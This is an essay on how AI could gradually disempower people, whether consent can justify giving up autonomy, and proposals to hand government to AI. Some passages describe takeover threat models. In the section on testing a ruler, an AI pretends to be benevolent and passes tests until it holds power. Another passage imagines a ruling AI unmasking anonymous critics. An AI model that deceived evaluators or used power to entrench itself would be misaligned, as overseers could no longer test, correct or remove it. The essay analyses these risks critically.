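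In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) worries that something similar will happen at work. Today's AI agents can do a lot but are unreliable. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, made its cars reliable by starting in parts of suburban Phoenix with sunny weather and new roads on a grid. Skorburg expects that most ways of making AI reliable will likewise require rebuilding human work around what AI can do, and this worries him more than a machine rebellion. Such rebuilding can be worthwhile, as when ports redesigned their docks for standard containers. It becomes reverse adaptation only if people lose sight of what the work was for.

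### Do people steer technology?

Critics often accuse writers like Ellul of technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes its strong form as the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. A weaker form holds that society also influences technology, but that technology has more momentum.

Social constructivists reply that people and their interests decide which technologies succeed. The standard example is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in 1984. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was daring to ride, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. Air-filled tyres were first meant to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't care about, but the racers took them up after they proved faster. Which bicycle was better depended on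 who was riding. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who holds that a technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

This is a good argument against strong determinism, and it applies to AI too. The chatbot that harmed Turkish students' learning and the one that largely avoided the harm used the same underlying model, and people had decided how each would behave.

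But people can shape technology and still get a result none of them wanted, as when each accounting firm decides freely and all end up worse off. Early choices also limit later ones. Parliament chose a standard track width for most new British railways in 1846, and by 1892 the Great Western Railway had to give up its wider track. People harmed by a technology may have had no part in choosing it. In 1993, Winner criticized constructivists for overlooking groups without a say while studying those who had influence.

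Rivals also limit people's choices. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for more than two centuries while no foreign power seriously threatened them, but they could not ignore modern weapons after American warships arrived in 1853. The defensible part of technological determinism is therefore a claim about competition and lock-in, which does not require technology to have a will or logic of its own.

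### Systems that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and four colleagues, applies this kind of claim to whole societies. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also depended on people's work, which has limited how badly they could treat people. As Duvenaud told Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI could end that need, and deliberate steering may be too weak on its own to keep these systems serving people.

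People would lose their wages and the influence that comes with a job. Duvenaud expects competition to push people out of important work even if everybody likes them. Once machines operate better than human surgeons, it will seem as reckless for a hospital to let a person operate as to let a child do it. People would also have a smaller share of the money that firms compete for, so firms would have less reason to make what people want.

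States would lose their reasons to bargain with citizens, and politicians would rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain what they mean. Duvenaud adds that people who live on a basic income could do little to improve their position except campaign for a bigger income, which would give governments another reason to restrict protest.

The cultural channel is less familiar. Culture here means the beliefs, habits and stories that people pass on to each other. Some of these harm the people who hold them, but a group whose beliefs stop it from working or having children will shrink or change those beliefs. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Duvenaud's example, the medieval Christian sect of the Cathars, is weaker because they disappeared largely as a result of a crusade and the Inquisition.

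If machines did the work, this limit would weaken. A society could come to believe that human judgement is worthless, or that spending resources on people is selfish, without weakening its economy or army. Machines would also produce much of the culture. They could pass ideas to each other without human involvement, and to people who spend most of the day talking to them.

When people lose influence in one system, they could lose it faster in the others. Suppose a country's AI companies come to pay most of its taxes. Ministers listen to them and subsidise more automation, so more people lose their wages. Most people ask the companies' chatbots about politics, and the chatbots describe all this as normal progress. Voters who accept that description don't object when the next ministry replaces its staff with AI.

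How much influence people would lose depends on how strongly the systems affect each other. If a loss of 10 points of influence leads to a further loss of 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total loss approaches 20 points. If each loss of 10 points leads to another of 12, the losses grow until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users want. A loyal AI would advise each accounting firm to delegate. Duvenaud's example is online video. Some people who make clickbait would rather make something educational, and some viewers regret watching it, but educational videos get fewer views. Even if every video maker had a loyal AI, clickbait would still get more views.

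Loyal AI might also help people see the trap and negotiate a way out, which Duvenaud calls the biggest reason for hope. But he cautions that people often see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate, as they did before the First World War, and that a government may not let its citizens have an AI that would help them organise effectively against it.

Delegation, however extensive, becomes permanent disempowerment only when no realistic way back remains. There is no sign yet that any society has reached that point. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate heavily may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode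 Human Influence* (2026). Supervisors can still overrule a machine, at least while they have the skill to know when they should.

### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, doubts that all of humanity would lose control in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI obeys its owners, the income from AI will go to people, and very capable AI can invest it for them. He also argues that the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and that these leaders should be able to reach an agreement because there are only dozens of them. Davidson thinks it is more likely that a few people will end up with nearly all the power, or that AI will turn out to be misaligned. He guesses that everyone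 losing power to aligned AI is ten times less likely than these dangers.

Whether Davidson is right makes little difference to most people. The residents of the imaginary town have no leverage whether one family controls the machinery or nobody does. Davidson agrees that elites could end up with extreme power without plotting to seize it, just by letting markets and competition run. He disputes who would still be in charge, but his objection doesn't challenge the claim that ordinary people would lose their leverage.

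Kulveit replies that the elite's position is weaker than it looks. Owners need a state to enforce their property rights. He expects an AI that works for a ministry to serve the ministry's interests more than those of whoever runs it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although the King has very little say in how the money is spent.

One commenter fairly objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649 and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. But British monarchs went on losing power for another two centuries with much less violence at home, and none has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708. Leaders who were losing control to AI might likewise resist at first, then accept a ceremonial role.

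Another commenter suggested that a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Davidson answered that a leader with aligned AI could hand power to a system that represents him, so he would not need the deal. Whether that works depends largely on how aligned AI performs compared with AI without the same safeguards. If it is slower or less capable, a leader in a close race may choose the other kind, even though he knows how to build a safe one.

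Davidson is also more optimistic about culture. He argues that people decide what sells as long as they have most of the money. He expects people whom AI exploits to visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose better flourish and are copied. This is a plausible account of how people might learn to avoid an addictive app, but it works less well when everyone shares the harm. Firms that delegate end at minus 9 and a firm that refuses ends at minus 9.99, so anyone who copies the most successful firms will copy the ones that delegate.

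Kulveit adds that culture shapes what people want to buy, so whoever produces most of it influences the buyers. Another commenter doubted that quantity would be decisive, because even if groups that favour people fund only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% may be as engaging as the rest, and people may like it better.

Davidson tried to make the best case for the thesis himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies stop selling the truthful kind, and people treat warnings as attacks from political opponents. Countries can't agree to slow down because they won't let each other inspect their AI. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large changes were unlikely. He also asked why the economy, culture and the state, which all serve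 people fairly well today, couldn't reinforce each other in people's favour. They could, as long as people keep enough money or votes to correct the first losses before they spread.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asks whether gradual scenarios describe a realistic mechanism. He finds that feedback only makes matters worse in both Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. People in these scenarios lose control without resisting, although historically people have often fought back. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

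This is a serious gap in the thesis. Resistance could stop a loss that would otherwise reinforce itself, but only if it succeeds, and Jedlička's examples had very different results. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread. The Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or crediting AI as a writer. The studios could not yet make their shows without them, and resistance is more promising while people still have work to withhold.

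Differences between countries could help. A country that kept people in charge would show others that it was possible and could supply experts to countries that had lost theirs, but it would have to survive competition from countries that automated faster. Jedlička does not claim to predict the outcome. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that past societies' recoveries do not guarantee a recovery when the challenge is an AI more capable than people.

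He thinks expectations alone could change the course of events, and he calls a large enough reaction to the approach of powerful AI a "social singularity". If enough people act on a warning, what it predicts may not happen. The warning is spreading. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported that researchers think the time to prepare is now.

Davidson would rather leave most of the work until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. Duvenaud accepts that AI will help people cooperate, but he expects their influence to shrink over the same period and doesn't know which will happen first. Waiting is also riskier for some losses than for others. A government can raise a tax within months of noticing a problem, but accounting firms that notice a shortage of experts will need years to train new ones,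 and may have nobody left who can teach them.

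## Whether people can freely give up their autonomy

When people get exactly the dependence they chose, it is harder to say what has gone wrong than it is with the accounting firms, which caused a shortage of experts that none of them wanted. For example, a healthy, well-informed woman of forty, whom nobody has tricked or pressured, might tell an AI system to choose her job, her home and her friends for the rest of her life, and to ignore her if she ever asks for control back. Other people would override her decision about her own life if they stopped her, but if they let her go ahead and then hold her to it, she may never make another decision about it.

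### Mill's slavery contract

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict what adults do in order to protect other people, but not for the adults' own good. Yet he defended the law's refusal to recognise a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave, an extreme case of giving up autonomy.

Mill argued that when a man sells himself into slavery, the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be ..." He thought we should leave people's choices alone out of concern for their liberty, and because a man's choice is evidence that he wants what he has chosen, or can at least put up with it. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. And because he has to stay, his staying is not evidence that he wants to.

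People give up some freedom whenever they join an army or take out a mortgage. Mill even opposed interfering with Mormon polygamy because the women had entered these marriages voluntarily, though he thought the practice put half the community in chains. In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the philosopher C. L. Ten concludes that voluntary slavery must be different because the slave gives up his freedom completely and permanently. Ten also considers a slave who comes to hate his life after a few years and stops obeying. A court that enforced the contract would be helping the owner harm someone who no longer consents, so Mill could refuse to enforce it without claiming to know what is good for the slave.

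In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Joel Feinberg (1983) held that respecting people's autonomy means respecting even their choice to give it up. He separates freedom, meaning how many options a person has, from the right to decide about one's own life, which he compares to a country's sovereignty. People can use that right to give up some of their options. A man might sell himself for ten million dollars to pay for medical research, which Feinberg finds no stranger than risking one's life to climb mountains. If Canada's parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, other countries that used threats to stop it would violate Canada's sovereignty, even though they were protecting its future independence.

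Feinberg still saw good reasons for courts not to enforce slavery contracts. The state would have to hunt down runaways and prosecute anyone who helped them, and a willing slave can obey without a contract. A slave also can't sign away his duties to others, so he is still responsible if he kills someone on his master's orders.

In practice, Mill and Feinberg could treat the woman in much the same way. She may follow the AI's instructions for as long as she likes, but no court has to make her continue after she changes her mind. Their disagreement matters more for smaller commitments. Feinberg discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and arranges to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes his wife promise never to let him cancel the gift. Years later he begs her to let him cancel it.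 Feinberg thinks her promise still binds her, though she might be right to break it if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable.

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, objects to treating the right to decide as absolute, even when a slight interference would save someone from enormous harm. But he also describes a sliding scale in Feinberg's later work. The more serious and irreversible the harm, the more clearly voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. On this scale, others would have to respect an impulsive decision to get a haircut, but not an impulsive promise of lifelong obedience.

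Sneddon's *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (2001) distinguishes between autonomous choices and autonomous people. Someone who sells herself into slavery may choose autonomously and then stop being an autonomous person. Sneddon thinks being an autonomous person matters more and can justify limits on particular choices. Feinberg accepts that her later life would not be autonomous but gives priority to her choice. On either view, her consent may be a good reason not to stop her, but it doesn't show that she has lost nothing.

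### When the alternatives have faded

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by getting used to having few options. His idea supports an argument about people who say they are happy to depend on machines:

1. If people like an arrangement only because they have lost the alternatives, their liking it does not justify it.
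2. People who have depended on machines for a long time may like it only for that reason.
3. So their contentment may not justify their dependence.

People can get used to bad conditions. In 1944, a year after the great famine in Bengal, a survey near Calcutta asked people about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, even though the widows were generally worse off. The economist Amartya Sen took this as evidence that the widows had learned to expect little, although some may have been unwilling to complain. Elster points out in *Sour Grapes* that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied with anything a government did to them.

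But adapting is often sensible. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has not deceived herself. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and *Disability, rationality, and justice* warns that routinely distrusting them is also an injustice. Begon (2015) argues in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that a preference can be a poor guide to what society owes people without being irrational. A man in a wheelchair may be content never to enter the town hall, but the town still owes him a ramp. Similarly, people who have grown up under machine rule could be rational and content and still have a claim to a vote.

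The argument also applies to people who value hard work and self-reliance, since they may have come to value these things because earlier generations had to work to survive. It doesn't apply to the woman who gives up control at forty, because she still has all her options when she chooses. Elster suggested checking whether people are free to do otherwise, which works in both directions. If they are, necessity cannot have shaped their preference. So the contentment of people who depend on machines is better evidence if they could realistically live another way.

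### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit revived an idea from ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree however gently his master treated him. Pettit calls this condition domination, which means living under a power that could interfere at will, even if it does not. Applied to machine rule, his account gives this argument:

1. People are unfree if someone can interfere at will in their most important choices.
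2. An AI system with final authority, or whoever controls it, could do so.
3. So people under its authority would be unfree, however well it treated them.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire employees for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time, so they speak only with the employer's permission. On Pettit's account, interference includes both removing people's options and deceiving people about them, and people can be dominated without noticing. *Digital Domination* (2025) adds that a slave will usually adjust his behaviour to what he thinks the master wants, so the master can control him without ever interfering.

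Pettit argues that freedom requires adequate rather than perfect protection, so we are not all unfree just because any passer-by could hit us. People have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

The argument is less certain when the AI itself would be the one dominating people. Pettit thinks a dominator must be an agent that knows it has the power to interfere. A company or ministry that controlled the AI would meet this condition, but an AI that nobody controlled might not, depending on what such a system can know. Another American philosopher, Niko Kolodny, thinks the more basic complaint is about being another person's inferior, and he limits this complaint to relations between human beings. On his view, some people could reasonably prefer a machine to a human boss because it would put nobody above them. Machine rule has this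 attraction only if no small group of people owns or directs the machine.

A defender could also say that engineers might build a system that could not act against people's interests. Such a system would be more like a good constitution than a kind master. But people would need to be able to check that it worked as promised and repair it if it didn't, and if they could do that, it would no longer have final authority over them.

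### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone could float in a tank for life, with electrodes attached to his brain, and believe that he was writing a great novel. Nozick expected most people to refuse. His example supports an argument about comfortable dependence:

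1. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in the machine.
2. They would refuse because they want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them.
3. So a life in which machines do everything that matters would lack something people want, however pleasant it felt.

Surveys support the prediction. In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of participants refused to plug in, but they may have had other reasons. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked American students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, but when he said they were millionaire artists in Monaco, only half chose to leave. Far more should have chosen Monaco if people cared about reality above all, so many seem to prefer whatever life they already have.

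Weijers then asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine. This scenario makes it harder to favour the status quo, and a small majority (55%) chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of participants would plug in, 53% would take a pill with similar effects on their experience, and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities. People may therefore dislike tanks and electrodes more than they dislike illusion. But the popularity of the ability-improving pill fits Nozick's explanation, because people who took it would still be acting in the real world.

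The experiments weaken the argument but don't refute it. About half of De Brigard's students would have given up a familiar life for a real one, which suggests that reality matters a good deal to many people. His results also imply that people born into comfortable dependence might refuse to leave it merely because they were used to it. Dependence on machines also doesn't have to resemble the tank. The woman in the imaginary town really is restoring her boat, but she can't have the experience of keeping the town fed because it needs her to, unless someone fakes it.

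### The case for deciding less

People often give up control for good reasons, such as making sure they do what they think best. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he asked to be freed. In a Philippine experiment from 2006, a bank offered customers a savings account that locked up their money until a date or balance they chose, and 28% accepted. After a year, the savings of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group.

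Some people want someone else to decide. In a 1992 Canadian study, 64% of the public thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they had cancer, but 59% of newly diagnosed cancer patients wanted their doctors to choose. Perhaps the healthy overestimated how much they would want to decide, or the patients were too frightened to think clearly. Either way, insisting that the patients choose would have been unkind. Monks and nuns go further and vow to obey a superior for life, which many describe as liberation from self-will.

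This is a strong case against equating autonomy with making many decisions. Someone who delegates her taxes and shopping may have more time to think about what she values. But these arrangements have limits that the woman's agreement with the AI lacks. The sailors untied Odysseus once the ship had passed the Sirens. The savings accounts had an end point, and patients can ask for a second opinion. A Catholic nun spends at least a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows before she takes permanent ones. Even then, she need not obey an order to sin, and no modern court will force her to return if she leaves.

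### People who never agreed

In 1689 the English Parliament promised its loyalty to William and Mary on behalf of its members and "their heirs and posterities, for ever". A century later Edmund Burke treated the promise as still binding. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* that no parliament has the right to bind people not yet born.

A permanent handover would bind people who never consented to it, including later generations and anyone who votes against it now, so consent can't justify it to them. Mill, writing about husbands and fathers, thought people should not be free to do as they like when acting for someone else. Feinberg, who allows an adult to give up nearly everything, says parents have a duty to keep a child's main options open until the child is old enough to choose.

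Every generation binds the next. Nobody alive agreed to the American constitution or chose their first language, and governments borrow money that today's children will have to repay. Lack of consent alone therefore can't make an arrangement wrong. It matters more whether the people who inherit the arrangement can change it. For example, Americans added a ban on alcohol to their constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

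Later generations might also be glad of a handover, especially if it prevented wars or cured diseases. But if they had never known anything else, Elster's doubt would apply to their gratitude. Refusing a handover also imposes a decision on later generations, who could suffer from wars or diseases it would have prevented. But they could still choose a handover themselves, whereas people born after a permanent one couldn't reverse it.

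### Five conditions

Together these arguments suggest when people's consent is enough to justify delegation:

- They are informed about what they are handing over and what could go wrong, because a mistaken choice may not reflect what they want.
- They have real alternatives. Otherwise their approval may only be an adaptation.
- The delegation is limited in scope. Mill's slave gave up everything at once.
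- They can reverse it. A short period without a way out may be acceptable, as it was for Odysseus, if they regain control afterwards.
- They can still challenge particular decisions while the arrangement lasts, so that they do not depend on a kind master.

The conditions for valid consent should become stricter as the stakes rise, in line with Feinberg's sliding scale. If someone delegates without meeting these conditions, her consent is not a good enough reason to hold her to the delegation later or to impose it on anyone else. This does not mean that others must stop her from delegating.

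| Condition | Navigation app | Lifelong automated financial guardian | Permanent transfer of lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Mostly | Only about the near future | No |
| Real alternatives | Yes | Yes at first, then no | No |
| Limited in scope | Yes | Barely | No |
| Reversible | Yes | No | No |
| Open to challenge | Yes | No | No |

A driver who follows a navigation app may not know why it recommends one road over another, and she may get worse at finding her own way. But little is at stake on each trip, and she can ignore an instruction or switch the app off. Doing without the app would be harder if towns took down their road signs because everybody used one.

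The financial guardian is a harder case. Suppose a gambler of thirty signs over his wages and savings for life to an AI that pays his bills, gives him an allowance and refuses to let him cancel. He has an excellent reason, but he can't know what he will need at sixty, and whoever controls his money also controls whether he can move house or leave a marriage. After decades without handling money, he may also be unable to manage it. Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, warned that adults who lose the right to choose soon lose the power of judgement. The guardian could pass the test if the gambler could cancel with 90 days' notice and appeal to an independent person in the meantime. The notice period would still protect him from a sudden urge to gamble. English law similarly lets people cancel a lasting power of attorney over their money for as long as they have the mental capacity to do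 so.

People cannot freely give a superintelligence permanent power to make their laws, even if every living adult votes for it. Nobody could know what laws people would need in two centuries, and the superintelligence could rewrite the rules for challenging its decisions. Feinberg's example of Canada joining the United States doesn't support such a transfer, because Canadians could vote in their new country. Parliaments already delegate power to central banks and courts, but Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because parliaments can monitor those bodies and take the power back. Such oversight would be hard with a superintelligence, which would understand people far better than they understood it.

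A defender could reply that people need not understand an authority's reasoning if the authority has a good record, just as patients need not understand medicine. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost answers that people must still be able to judge the record for themselves, and that expertise does not give anyone the right to rule. A permanent transfer is also a problem because people could do nothing if the authority started to perform badly.

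A smaller delegation could be acceptable, such as letting an AI draft laws for ten years at a time while an elected parliament decided whether to adopt them. The parliament would have to keep writing some laws itself, even if it did so less well. If after ten years nobody could write a law without the AI, the parliament could hardly use its right to end the arrangement. Mill recommended juries and local self-government partly because citizens learn to judge public business by doing it.

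## The proposal to hand government to AI on purpose

Giving a superintelligence permanent power to make laws would meet none of the five conditions for valid consent. Some people in the AI industry still favour a handover of roughly this kind, and others expect one whether or not they want it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes a handover from successionism, which almost everyone in AI safety rejects. Supporters of a handover put human interests first, but think AI might serve those interests better if it were in control.

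Some AI leaders take their picture of success from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which describe a rich civilisation run by benevolent AIs called Minds. Parekh notes that Elon Musk calls the novels the best picture of an AI future. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, once called the Culture the closest picture of a good AI future. Banks's humans have more power than the residents of the imaginary town. They can leave, and when the Culture votes to go to war, a faction that opposes the war breaks away.

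### From constitutional guard to "God"

Alexander's essay presents five forms of handover, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power.

A Kemalist AI would guard a constitution, much as Turkey's generals long considered themselves guardians of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. It could leave elections and ministries to people and step in only if, say, a president cancelled an election. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back people who want power, and an AI that can intervene would be a stronger barrier than a written constitution alone. But an AI strong enough to stop any government could also change the constitution it guards. Turkey's army forced out governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997, and twice oversaw the writing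 of a new constitution.

*President Claude*, a paper named after Anthropic's chatbot, suggests making an AI the head of government. People could keep a good deal of power if voters could replace the AI and an elected legislature controlled its budget. These limits work on human presidents partly because officials can refuse illegal orders. If copies of the same AI also staffed the ministries, no human officials would be there to refuse such orders.

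A Parliament of Angels would presumably divide power among several benevolent AIs. The name recalls another remark of Madison's, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Several AIs could catch each other's mistakes, unless they had learned from similar data and therefore made the same ones.

In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI Night Watchman might prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, while people went on arguing about schools and taxes. This would preserve much of collective self-government, but someone would have to decide where the watchman's job ends, and an AI with final authority would make that decision itself. For example, if parents refused a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, the AI would decide whether to treat the refusal as violence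 or as outside its job.

In the version called God, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this version. The AI would have to judge well without instructions, as well as do what people ask. Alexander's claim is conditional, so someone could agree with it and still think people will never have good enough grounds to give the instruction.

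Teslo finds few concrete accounts of how a handover would work, and considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. Any handover needs someone to decide when an AI has earned enough trust, and that decision may depend on steps that AI companies take much earlier. If AI systems do most of the designing and testing of their successors, people will have to rely on AI to tell them whether the final system is safe. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Being Against Handoverism* that the evaluation group Apollo Research has warned about this kind of handoff inside companies and wants governments to receive reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated.

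### The case for a better provider

Supporters of handing government to AI argue that people should choose who governs the way they choose a plumber, by who does the job better. In their view, the state exists to keep people safe and healthy and to settle their disputes fairly. If an AI could do this with fewer mistakes and less corruption, they argue, people would lose a lot by insisting on human officials.

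Albania has already tried a small version of this. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement and promised it would make government contracts free of corruption. Three months later, a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. An AI minister can be only as independent as the people who run it allow, though the case doesn't show that Diella itself worked badly.

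The argument has more force when lives are at stake. According to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) report for the news site Axios, Amodei and others think that if AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep people in control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars would cut that to 10,000, insisting on human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. Bad government can kill far more people than bad driving, so the same reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to government.

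The comparison works for the cars but is weaker for government. Nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and the passenger still chooses where to go. Engineers can compare thousands of driverless cars with human drivers over millions of miles, and a city can take the cars off the road if they perform badly. A country has only one government at a time, and its citizens disagree about what that government should aim for. Suppose a lower speed limit would save 200 lives a year but add 50 million hours to drivers' travel time, or 250,000 hours for each life saved. An AI might estimate both figures better than any ministry, but the country would still have to decide whether to accept the trade. People have to agree on what they want from a government before they can pick the best provider, and reaching that agreement is a large part of what governments do.

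People can also get good service without governing themselves. Under governors appointed by London, Hong Kong rose from poverty to an income per person about as high as Britain's by 1997. Many residents nevertheless wanted free elections, and in 2014 protesters occupied main roads for 79 days to demand them. In 2020 the Chinese government imposed a security law that sharply reduced residents' freedoms, and they had no vote that could stop it. Their experience suggests that even people who care mostly about good service may need self-government to keep that service.

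Supporters of a handover can answer that human rulers are dangerous too. Mao Zedong's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960, and nobody in China could vote him out. With obedient AI, the next dictator could rule without loyal soldiers and officials. If the realistic alternative to rule by AI is rule by a few people who command such systems, a ruler with no greed or fear may look safer. Some supporters fear even worse outcomes. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that AI rule was not his preferred outcome added that it was still much better than his greatest fear, "which is that we might all die".

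The danger from human rulers is a good reason to build AI that refuses to help a tyrant. But an AI could protect people without ruling them, as a soldier does by refusing to fire on a crowd. The danger therefore supports giving AI some power to refuse, and perhaps a Kemalist AI or a Night Watchman. It gives much less support to an AI president or the form called God, which would put everything people decide under the AI's authority.

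### Testing a ruler before it rules

Teslo objects that it is unclear how people could ever tell whether an AI is benevolent. Suppose people are 80% confident that a system is benevolent, and then test it for several years. If a benevolent system is sure to pass and one that only pretends to be benevolent fails 90% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence to 97.6% (0.8 ÷ 0.82). But a clever pretender might recognise the tests and behave well until it was in power. If such a pretender were also sure to pass, people should still be only 80% confident after the tests.

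Whether that is enough depends on what happens if they are wrong. The table compares a permanent handover with a revocable one, using invented values. The revocable one does less good because people have to maintain the institutions and skills they would need to take back control.

| | If the AI is benevolent | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent handover | +100 | −1,000 |
| Revocable handover | +80 | −50 |

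At 80% confidence, the permanent handover has an average value of −120 and the revocable one +54. At 97.6%, the values are about 73 and 77, so the revocable handover is still slightly better. People would have to be more than 97.9% sure before the permanent one came out ahead. They would also have to be sure how the AI will behave once nobody can stop it, which no test can measure directly.

A handover could become permanent even if its designers meant to leave a way back. Zhou (2026) reports in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that Claude Fable 5.2 can often identify him from his unpublished essays, or from ten or twelve of his messages to Claude. A ruling AI with this ability could identify anonymous critics, making it harder for people to organise against it. This would matter mainly if the AI weren't benevolent, which is when people would need a way back.

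Zhou's main objection would apply even to an AI that passed every test. Some AI safety writers have hoped that an AI could follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want in common if they knew more and had thought more. Zhou denies that even one person has one. He describes each person, group and AI as a coalition of wills that struggle for control. He argues that no settlement between them can let everyone win, so a permanent peace would leave some of them as permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

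Every government creates losers, but in a democracy they can try again. Opponents of British membership of the European Community lost a referendum by two to one in 1975 and won one in 2016, and the people who lost in 2016 can campaign to rejoin. Zhou's argument is therefore most persuasive against permanent AI government. It is less persuasive against a Night Watchman that left people to settle most disputes themselves, though even a Night Watchman would have to rule against someone who wanted a right to use violence.

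He also wants his refusal on record: "I do not consent." Teslo similarly asks how most of humanity would come to consent to such a regime. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the problem starts before any handover, because nobody voted for the race to build machines that can replace people. A handover changes who governs, and countries often hold a referendum on much smaller constitutional changes. The reply that nobody voted for the steam engine either, though fair for most technologies, is therefore weaker here.

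### What opponents would do instead

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that a handover is a bad outcome but complains that its opponents have no plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is worse or wouldn't last long. In his view, most AI companies and their leaders have nothing better to offer but know that people don't want a handover, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope someone will work out the details later.

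His complaint also applies to the revocable handover in the table. Suppose keeping people in charge slows a country's AI, creating a 1% chance that a rival's dangerous AI overtakes it and causes the −1,000 outcome. At 97.6% confidence in the country's own AI, the average value of the revocable handover drops from 77 to 66, below the 73 of the permanent one. This assumes the permanent ruler could reliably stop the rival. If it could, even a small risk of instability would favour giving up control permanently, which explains why some people who dislike the idea still defend it.

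The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed one alternative, in which people would supervise trustworthy AI that monitors other AI and stays ahead of misaligned systems, so that none of them becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but points out a large gap in it. The scheme needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

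Parekh would avoid a single ruler. He expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people instead of one or two AIs running everything. If each AI were loyal to its user, no single system could take over easily. But competition would still push people to delegate, and accounting firms with loyal AI advisers would still stop training juniors. Mowshowitz quotes a similar point from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. He thinks it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up speeding up AI's arrival and handing more of themselves over to it.

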